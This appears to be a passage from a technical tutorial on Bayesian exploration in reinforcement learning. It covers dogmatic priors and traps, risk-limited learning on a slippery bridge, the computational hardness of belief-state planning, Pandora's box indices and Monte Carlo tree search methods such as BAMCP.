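With ε = 0.05, the agent is 95% sure that departing from its policy leads to hell, and it expects to earn at most 0.048 if it departs. It will stick to a policy that earns only 0.06, even if another would earn 0.9. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, an agent earns 1 point for each binary digit it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can make it follow a policy that is right a third of the time, although random guessing would be right half the time.

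Such an agent still learns to predict the results of the actions it takes. Likewise, a learner that always takes the detour in our grid correctly expects 2 points per trip. So a learner's accurate predictions about the actions it takes are no evidence that its beliefs about other actions are right.

The argument depends on the agent believing that departures lead to a trap. Leike and Hutter note that in an ergodic MDP, where the learner can recover from any mistake, a Bayes-optimal policy becomes optimal in the long run if its planning horizon grows without limit. The original grid is similar because any p below 1 justifies a check if the learner has enough trips to make.

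Leike and Hutter regard the priors in their proofs as unnatural, so a designer is unlikely to write one by accident. But their result shows that no general guarantee can protect a Bayesian agent from a bad prior when the agent may believe in traps. Some designers may also want this effect. Ebtekar and Cohen deliberately give their agent a pessimistic prior that allows for a large loss, which discourages unfamiliar actions, and they leave exploration to mentors.

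### Three priors on a slippery bridge

*Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) compared priors in a simulation where a learner had to cross a narrow bridge in a 20 by 20 grid without entering dangerous cells. The learner could recognise danger up to two steps away but didn't know how reliably its moves worked, so the unknown was a set of transitions rather than a reward. Each move succeeded 96% of the time and otherwise sent the learner in a random direction.

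One part of the program looked for reward. Another estimated the risk of entering a dangerous cell within two steps and blocked any action whose risk might exceed a limit. If every action exceeded the limit, the program chose the one with the lowest estimated risk.

In the version with five actions, an uninformative prior gave each possible result of a move a probability of 20%. A weak prior gave the intended result 75%, and an accurate prior gave it 96%. The table shows averages over ten runs. A failure means the learner entered a dangerous cell, which ended the episode.

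| Prior | Risk limit | Episodes | Successful crossings | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | 1% | 1,500 | 506 | 418 |
| Uninformative | 33% | 500 | 404 | 54 |
| Weak | 1% | 500 | 385 | 0.5 |
| Accurate | 1% | 500 | 407 | 14 |
| Accurate | 0.33% | 500 | 421 | 1.1 |
| Standard method without the risk check | None | 1,500 | 415 | 991 |

With the uninformative prior and a 1% limit, the learner crossed fewer than 30 times in its first 500 episodes and often got stuck repeating a single action. When it first came near danger, every action seemed too risky, and equally so, so it chose one at random. If it chose to stay where it was and nothing bad happened, its estimate of the chance that staying would send it into a particular neighbouring cell fell from 1/5 to 1/6, while the estimates for the other actions remained at 1/5. Staying then looked safest, so the learner kept choosing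 it and learned nothing about the other actions until it happened to slip into another cell.

The weak prior led to fewer failures than the accurate one at the same risk limit. It assigned a 6.25% chance to slipping in any particular wrong direction, when the real chance was 1%, so the learner stayed further from the edge. The learner also needed about 300 episodes to find a nearly optimal route, compared with about 200 with the accurate prior.

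However, a stricter limit was a better way to make the learner cautious than a pessimistic prior. With the accurate prior and a limit of 0.33%, failures fell to 1.1, and the learner found a nearly optimal route in about 150 episodes. When Mitta and colleagues added diagonal moves, the learner made only 18 crossings in 500 episodes with the weak prior and a 1% limit, but 430 with the accurate prior and a 0.33% limit. These results come from one small world, but they suggest that a designer who wants more caution should set a stricter limit and keep the prior as accurate as possible. This is possible only if someone knows what an accurate prior would be.

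### Allowing for doubt about the prior

A designer can widen the prior by including the possibility that the original estimate is wrong. Suppose p = 0.98 comes from records of other buildings, and half of all such cells are bad if those records don't apply here. Over a hundred trips, a check loses 3.7 points on average if the records apply and gains 292 if they don't. The learner should therefore check if there is more than about a 1.2% chance that the records don't apply. At that chance, the combined probability that the cell is bad is 0.974, the Bayesian threshold.

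This remedy loses little if the pessimistic estimate is right, but only because a visit can do limited harm. If a bad cell gives −1,000,000, a check over a hundred trips would lose about 500,000 points on average even at p = 0.5, so doubts about the records wouldn't change the choice. A wider prior also isn't enough if the learner still avoids the state, because the prior can't change without evidence.

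### Forcing a check

A designer can instead make the learner enter the cell once, whatever its prior. In the original grid, this limits the loss to 16 points, as optimism does. But if the cell is a trap, the forced check can destroy a learner that an accurate pessimistic prior would have protected.

In larger worlds, a designer may not know which beliefs need checking. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) surveys ways to add exploration to Bayesian agents. In one method, BayesExp, an agent that expects to learn more than a threshold amount by exploring spends a period seeking information instead of reward. The threshold can fall over time, so the agent eventually explores things it had considered unpromising.

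A confident prior delays this kind of exploration too, even when the prior is wrong, because the learner expects a visit to provide less information. In the grid, it expects 1 bit at p = 0.5 but only 0.14 bits at p = 0.98.

Posterior sampling offers partial protection. At p = 0.98, it takes an average of 42 detours over a hundred trips, because it enters the cell once it draws the hypothesis that the cell is good. It loses 255 points instead of 600 if the cell is good, and 14 points on average if the cell is bad.

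Leike and Hutter warn that BayesExp has to take actions that it already rates as likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. A designer who forces checks in effect overrules the learner's estimate of danger, which makes sense only if there is reason to think the estimate is wrong or if the possible harm is small.

### Bringing in outside information

Information from another source can correct a prior without a dangerous visit, as the extra feedback did in BeanFest. But a learner with a wrong prior will misjudge how useful that information is. At p = 0.98 and a hundred trips, it calculates that a fully reliable answer is worth 12 points. If half of such cells are actually good, the answer is worth 300 points on average. A learner that decides when to ask will therefore ask too rarely, so the designer may need to schedule questions or let people volunteer information.

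The answer also has to be reliable enough to overcome the prior. If a person who is right 90% of the time says the cell is good, p falls from 0.98 to 0.84, and the learner checks the cell. If p starts at 0.999, the same answer lowers it only to 0.99, and the learner still stays away.

Supervised experience could also correct a wrong prior. The mouse model predicts that forced exposure to the object would make timid mice confident sooner, and a mentor could lead a robot through a state it has been avoiding. In both cases, someone has to know beforehand that the visit is safe. If the robot's supervisors have avoided the same state for the same reason, their advice won't correct its mistake.

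## Why exact solutions fail in large domains

Even with a perfect prior, a learner can follow the Bayesian rule only if it can compute the best plan in a reasonable time. We did this by hand for one unknown cell, but a computer may not be able to do it for twenty.

### Counting belief states

Suppose a world has n unknown cells, each with a fixed type that doesn't depend on the others. For each cell, the learner knows that it is good, knows that it is bad, or hasn't seen it yet, so there are 3ⁿ possible beliefs for each position the learner can be in.

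| Unknown cells | Beliefs per position | Belief states on a map with 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 300 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 5.9 million |
| 20 | 3.5 billion | 350 billion |

With one unknown reward, the problem remains easy on a map of any size because the learner has to solve only three ordinary planning problems. It first solves the map with the unknown cell marked as good, then with the cell marked as bad. In the third version, entering the cell ends the problem and gives a reward equal to the average, under the prior, of what the learner would earn from there in the first two versions. With ten unknown cells, the same method requires solving 59,049 planning problems.

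Noisy rewards make the number of belief states grow much faster, because the learner has to remember how often each cell has given +2 and how often −20. Over at most ten passes, one cell has 66 pairs of counts, so ten such cells have 66¹⁰ combinations, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁸. One noisy cell is still manageable, since even a hundred passes allow only 5,151 pairs. Without a limit on the number of passes, there are infinitely many belief states. *Active Learning of MDP Models*, by Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues, points this out for the similar case of unknown transitions.

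### Why the count can mislead

A problem can have many possible beliefs and still be easy to solve. If our grid had ten copies in a row, each with its own unknown cell and detour, a learner that had to cross all ten on every trip would have 59,049 possible beliefs. But nothing it found in one copy would affect what it should do in another, so it could apply the threshold formula to each copy separately. This would no longer work if the cells could be traps, because a learner that died in the first copy would also lose the rewards in the other nine.

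The order of visits can make a problem hard even when nothing is uncertain. Suppose a map has many side cells like the one in our earlier example, each giving a reward once per trip, and the learner knows that all of them are worth visiting. It still has to find the shortest route through them. This is the travelling salesman problem, which is NP-hard. Ten cells can be visited in about 3.6 million orders, and twenty in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸.

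The learner's plan also needs a next step for every possible result, because each result can change what is worth checking next. If two unknown shortcuts lead to the same goal and the first turns out to be good, the learner may have no reason to check the second. Checking ten two-valued cells can produce 1,024 sequences of results, and checking twenty can produce more than a million.

### Visiting the nearest unknown state first

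The obvious shortcut of always going to the nearest remaining unknown cell can make the route longer than necessary. Suppose a learner stands in a corridor with unknown cells 1 and 5 steps to its right and 2 and 10 steps to its left. If it always picks the nearest, it goes right, left, right and left again, which takes 26 steps. Visiting both cells on the right first and then both on the left takes 20.

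Koenig (1999), in *Exploring Unknown Environments with Real-Time Search or Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the nearest-first rule, which people had believed was a good way to explore, doesn't minimise the time a learner needs in the worst case. *Neural Online Graph Exploration* (2020) reports that if the learner can move freely between places, the nearest-first route is longer than the best one by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of places, and that no other known method has a better guarantee for general maps.

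The loss can be much larger when some moves work in only one direction. *Explicit Planning for Efficient Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Tang and Yao, 2019) describes a tower with a staircase on one side and rooms on the other. On each floor, the learner can climb further or cross into the room. Each room leads only to the room below, and the bottom room leads back to the start. If the tower has ten floors and each room needs one visit, the best plan is to climb to the top and come down through every room, which takes 20 steps.

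A learner that always visits the nearest unexplored room goes into the bottom room first and returns to the start after 2 steps. It then climbs to the second floor and returns after 4, and so on, for a total of 2 + 4 + … + 20 = 110 steps over ten floors. With fifty floors, it takes 2,550 steps instead of 100. Zhang and colleagues call this a distance trap. Their general result covers a domain with n states and m actions, where the learner has to try each action d times. Some popular exploration strategies need a number of steps proportional to n²md, while the best plan needs only nmd.

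A learner that takes its best known action but moves at random 10% of the time does far worse. Suppose the bottom room gives 1 point and the top room occasionally gives a very large reward. The learner will probably find the bottom room first and keep returning to it. In a ten-floor tower, its chance of then reaching the top room through random moves is about two in a trillion per attempt.

To find the best order, Zhang and colleagues add the list of remaining visits, D, to the learner's state. The smallest expected number of steps needed to complete the list from position s is

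C(D, s) = 1 + min over a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · C(D′, s′)

where D′ is the list after the current step, and C is zero once the list is empty. This is a Bellman equation that counts steps instead of rewards. It is also slow to solve, because ten required visits already produce 1,024 possible lists. Zhang and colleagues note that even if every move has a certain result and no action needs more than one try, the problem is NP-hard.

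A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper in 2019, objected that the method has no guarantee while the learner is still learning its map. This objection doesn't apply to our learner, which already has a correct map. However, the method takes the list of visits as given, while a Bayes-optimal learner also has to choose which visits are worth making and may revise that choice after each one.

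### Planning with hidden information

When the learner can see the full state, a computer can find the best policy in time polynomial in the number of states. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) proved that planning is PSPACE-complete when the learner sees the state only partially. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A fast method for any PSPACE-complete problem would make every problem in PSPACE quick to solve, including every problem in NP. Most researchers doubt that such a method exists, but nobody has proved that it can't.

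Our learner's problem is partially observable because the learner can't see the types of the unknown cells. But the 1987 result covers a much wider class of problems, in which the hidden part of the state may change at every step and the learner may get only indirect clues about it. Our cells never change, and the learner finds out each cell's type on the first visit. A special case can be easier than the general problem, so the 1987 result doesn't prove that planning with unknown cells is PSPACE-complete. The travelling salesman example does show that planning is NP-hard on maps with many side cells.

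The learner always knows its own belief, so a Bayes-adaptive MDP is fully visible. A computer can therefore solve it in time polynomial in the number of belief states, but that number grows exponentially with the number of unknown cells, so full visibility doesn't help much in large domains. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* makes the general point that planning may take more than polynomial time when a problem's description is very short compared with the system it describes.

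*The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that, for partially observable problems in general, finding the best policy is at least as hard as any problem in NP, even if the search is limited to policies short enough to write down.

### Pandora's box

Pandora's problem, which Martin Weitzman introduced in economics in 1979, has just as many possible beliefs as the problem with unknown cells but is easy to solve. A searcher faces n closed boxes. She knows how likely each possible prize is in each box, but has to pay to open a box and see what it contains. She can open as many boxes as she likes, one at a time, and then keeps one of the prizes she has found.

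Suppose she already has a prize worth y and considers opening one more box, with cost c and unknown prize v. If she then keeps the better prize, opening the box gains her an average of

E[ max(v − y, 0) ] − c

The box's index, τ, is the value of y at which this gain is zero:

E[ max(v − τ, 0) ] = c

For a box that costs 1 to open and contains 10 or 0 with equal probability, the equation is 0.5 · (10 − τ) = 1, so τ = 8. It is worth opening this box if the best prize so far is below 8.

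Weitzman proved that the searcher should open the boxes in descending order of their indices and stop when her best prize exceeds the index of every unopened box. Suppose a second box also costs 1 and always contains 6. Its index is 5, so she opens the risky box first. She takes the 10 if she finds it and otherwise opens the second box, for an average of 0.5 · 9 + 0.5 · 4 = 6.5. In the opposite order, she would average 6, because she would always pay for both.

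### Why the index works

*Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (Beyhaghi and Kleinberg, 2019) describes a newer proof that explains why one number per box is enough. A hypothetical investor pays the cost of 1 to open the risky box and receives any value above 8 if the searcher keeps the prize. He has an even chance of receiving 2, so he breaks even on average as long as she always keeps a 10. For the searcher, the box is now free to open and contains either 8 or 0.

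If every box has an investor, the most she can finish with is the highest of these capped prizes. Weitzman's rule always achieves this. It also makes her keep any prize that exceeds its box's index, since no unopened box has a higher index, so the investors break even. Her average is therefore the same if she pays the opening costs herself. Under any other policy, she sometimes leaves behind a prize that an investor needed to break even, or finishes with a lower capped prize, and neither can raise her average.

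With n boxes and s possible prizes in each, there may be sⁿ different histories. Beyhaghi and Kleinberg note that a plan covering all of them could have been very complex. Instead, the searcher calculates n numbers and sorts them.

### Taking a box unopened

If the searcher may take a box without opening it, then in the example she can open the risky box and, if it is empty, take the second one unopened, since she already knows it contains 6. This raises her average from 6.5 to 7.

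When prizes are uncertain, the option to take a box unopened makes it much harder to choose the order. Suppose an unopened box is worth 0.4 on average. A searcher with nothing can keep it as a fallback, leaving it until last and taking it unopened to save the opening cost. Once she has a prize worth 0.5, she would never take that box unopened, but she may still want to open it in case it contains more. Its best place in the order therefore depends on what she finds in other boxes, and an index for each box can't capture this.

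*Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (Fu, Li and Liu, 2022) proved that finding the best policy is NP-hard. In its construction, every box contains 0, ½ or 1 and is worth less than ½ on average. The searcher takes a 1 as soon as she finds it. If she finds ½, she switches to Weitzman's rule for the remaining boxes. If every box but the last contains 0, she takes the last one unopened. Her only remaining choice is the order in which to open boxes while she has found only zeros.

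They then show that a fast method for finding this order would also solve the partition problem, a standard NP-hard problem that asks whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums:

1. Each number on the list determines the opening cost and probabilities of one box.
2. An additional box is so expensive to open that the searcher leaves it until last, but its index is so high that she opens it immediately if she finds ½.
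3. Another additional box divides the order into the boxes before it and those after it.
4. Fu and colleagues choose the costs and probabilities so that the best order makes the two groups' sums as equal as possible. The best order therefore reveals whether an exact split exists.

The problem's difficulty depends on the middle prize of ½. If every box contains either 0 or 1, a computer can find the best policy quickly, even though the searcher may take boxes unopened.

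### Approximate solutions for boxes

A searcher can guarantee at least half of the best possible average payoff by choosing the better of two simple policies. One is Weitzman's rule, which never takes an unopened box, and the other is to take the box with the highest average value without opening any. Any policy's average payoff is the sum of what it gets from opened boxes and what it gets from unopened ones. Weitzman's rule yields at least the first amount and the other policy yields at least the second, so the better of the two yields at least half of the sum.

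Beyhaghi and Kleinberg improved the guarantee to about 63% with policies that fix in advance which box, if any, to leave closed and the order in which to open the rest. There are only n + 1 such policies to compare. Beyhaghi and Cai (2022), in another paper called *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection*, show that the best of them always earns at least 80% of the optimum and that this figure can't be improved. An earlier paper on wireless networks had proved the same bound for boxes with a finite number of possible prizes.

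Both 2022 papers also give algorithms that come as close to the optimum as the designer likes, in time polynomial in the number of boxes. The exponent can grow as the permitted error shrinks, so a policy guaranteed to achieve 99% of the optimum may take far longer to compute than one guaranteed to achieve 80%. Beyhaghi and Cai also found that some optimal policy uses only two fixed orders and switches between them at most once, so the best policy can be simple even though it is hard to find.

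### How boxes differ from states on a map

A searcher can open any box next at a fixed cost, but the number of steps a learner needs to reach an unknown state depends on where it is. Entering a bad cell harms the learner, while the searcher loses only the known cost of opening a box. The learner can also pass through several good cells on every trip, whereas the searcher keeps only one prize.

Pandora's problem fits better when the learner can ask about a route before using it. Suppose a robot has one trip to make and several separate routes to choose from, each with an unknown cell like ours. It can pay for a reliable answer about any of them before setting off. If a query costs c, a route's index is

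τ = 8 − c / (1 − p)

At p = 0.5 and c = 1, the index is 6, which is higher than the detour's 2 points, so the robot should ask. If another route has p = 0.2 and c = 3, its index is 4.25, so the robot should ask about that route only if the first turns out to be bad.

If a safety rule forbids the robot to enter an unknown cell without asking, this is Weitzman's problem and the indices give the best plan. Without the rule, the robot can also enter without asking, so it faces the harder version of the problem but might collect more reward.

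### Estimating the value of information

Optimism and posterior sampling keep planning manageable by working with one complete world at a time. Other methods try to follow the Bayesian rule more closely. Dearden, Friedman and Andre's *Model based Bayesian Exploration* (1999) adds an estimate of the value of information to each action's expected reward.

For each possible world, the learner calculates how much reward it would get by taking a certain action now and acting perfectly in that world afterwards. It averages these totals, weighting each world by how likely it believes that world to be. It then calculates how much it would gain by learning an action's true total. This gain is zero unless the knowledge would change its choice, either because another action is better than the current favourite or because the favourite is worse than the runner-up. The learner picks the action with the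 highest sum of average total and expected gain.

We can see what the method loses by applying it to the grid with ten trips and p = 0.6, treating each trip as one choice.

| First trip | Total if good (40%) | Total if bad (60%) | Average | Expected gain | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 80 | 4 | 34.4 | 15.4 | 49.8 |
| Detour | 74 | 20 | 41.6 | 8.6 | 50.2 |

The learner takes the detour, although checking averages 34.4 points and avoiding the cell on every trip earns only 20. The mistake comes from counting the 74 points that the learner would earn if it took one detour and then used the short route nine times, knowing that the cell was good. But the detour reveals nothing about the cell, so the learner never checks. With four or more trips left, the method checks the cell only if p is below 0.55, while the Bayesian threshold continues to rise as the number of trips grows.

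Dearden and colleagues describe their estimate as myopic and say that the most challenging direction for future work is to calculate the value of information in full. They tested their method in two mazes, with 18 and 56 states, where the learner had to carry flags to a goal and lost 10 points whenever it entered a certain square. Their method did better than a standard model-based one, mainly because the learner stopped entering the harmful square after a few attempts. The most accurate version, which repeatedly sampled and solved complete worlds, took about ten times as much computation as a version that repaired old samples.

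Like the robot that sampled lava weights, this learner can miss a rare harm. If a cell has a 1% chance of being bad, there is an 82% chance that it is bad in none of 20 sampled worlds. If it is bad in one of them, the learner treats the harm as 5% likely, five times the correct figure.

### Searching a tree of possible futures

With tree search, the learner avoids listing every belief state and examines only futures that could follow from its present situation. BAMCP, which Guez, Silver and Dayan introduced in 2012, does this by simulation. Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, describe how it works:

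1. The program draws one complete world from the learner's current belief.
2. It simulates a future in that world, favouring actions that have done well in earlier simulations and adding a bonus for actions it has rarely tried.
3. When it reaches a history it hasn't simulated before, it adds that history to the tree and uses a simpler policy to play out the rest.
4. It uses the total reward to update the average for every action along the way.

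After many simulations, the learner takes the action with the highest average return, observes the result and searches again. Each branch of the tree represents a different history of observations, so the plan can depend on what the learner finds. BAMCP converges to the Bayes-optimal policy as the number of simulations grows.

With a limited number of simulations, BAMCP can miss the benefit of gathering information. Schulze and Evans tested it on active reinforcement learning, where the learner pays to see a reward. One task had two options that paid off 20% and 80% of the time, and each query cost 0.5. Over 30 rounds, BAMCP almost never paid for a query, though it should have queried from the start. A query is worthwhile only if the learner uses the answer well afterwards, and in most simulated futures it didn't. Because the learner rarely made real queries, the simple policy used in simulations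 had little data to learn from and stayed poor.

BAMCP++, a version modified by Schulze and Evans, simulates several futures from a new history before estimating which actions are promising, so a few bad results are less likely to rule out a query. The simple policy also learns during each simulation, which lets the program account for how an answer could be useful later.

With 200,000 simulations per decision, BAMCP++ was nearly optimal on the two-option task when there were more than 15 rounds, but with 12 rounds it still made too few queries. The table gives average rewards on larger tasks. A fork is a world with only one real choice, which comes at the start in an early fork and at the end in a late fork. The comparison methods either query each action a fixed number of times or use Krueger and colleagues' rule, which estimates how many queries it would take to change the learner's decision.

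| Task | BAMCP++ | Fixed number of queries | Rule by Krueger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 random worlds | 60.2 | 55.7 | 48.5 |
| Late fork, 30 episodes | 27.4 | 25.6 | 25.7 |
| Early fork, 30 episodes | 23.8 | 23.7 | 22.8 |
| Late fork, 50 episodes | 43.5 | 45.2 | 42.1 |
| Early fork, 50 episodes | 32.9 | 42.9 | 39.3 |

BAMCP++ did best on the random worlds, which had five states and three actions, and on the shorter forks. On the longer forks, it did worse than a learner that queried everything a fixed number of times. The hardest task had only ten states, but it required planning over 250 steps with the same number of simulations. Schulze and Evans also found that the original BAMCP quickly got worse on an ordinary exploration task as they lengthened the paths, so having to query rewards wasn't the only cause of its problems.

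### Rare harms in simulated futures

All the rewards in these tests were small, so they don't show whether tree search would detect a rare disaster. Suppose that in our grid a bad cell gives −1,000,000 and p is 0.01%. With ten trips, checking gains about 60 points but loses an average of 100, so the learner should take the detour. But if it runs 10,000 simulations, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains a bad cell, in which case the search would favour checking.

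More simulations make this less likely, but a long plan divides them among many branches, and a harm that can occur only late in the plan may appear in very few simulations. The search can also make the opposite mistake, a simulated version of the hot stove effect. If an early simulation of a promising branch contains a severe harm, the program may rarely simulate that branch again.

A designer who knows which harms are possible can reduce both errors by simulating those harms more often than they would occur and giving each one less weight. For example, the program could draw the bad cell in half of its simulations instead of 0.01% of them, then count each bad result 0.0002 times and each good result about twice. The average would still be correct, and the program would almost certainly simulate the harm at least once. This works only for harms that the designer has included in the prior.

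### Making the problem smaller

A designer can sometimes shrink a problem enough to solve it exactly. Suppose the best route through an unknown cell would be worth less than a route over known ground, even if every unknown reward along it were as high as possible. If the cells are independent, the learner can then avoid that cell and remove it from its belief. In a world with twenty unknown cells, this may leave only three that could change the best route, which would reduce the number of beliefs per position from 3.5 billion to 27.
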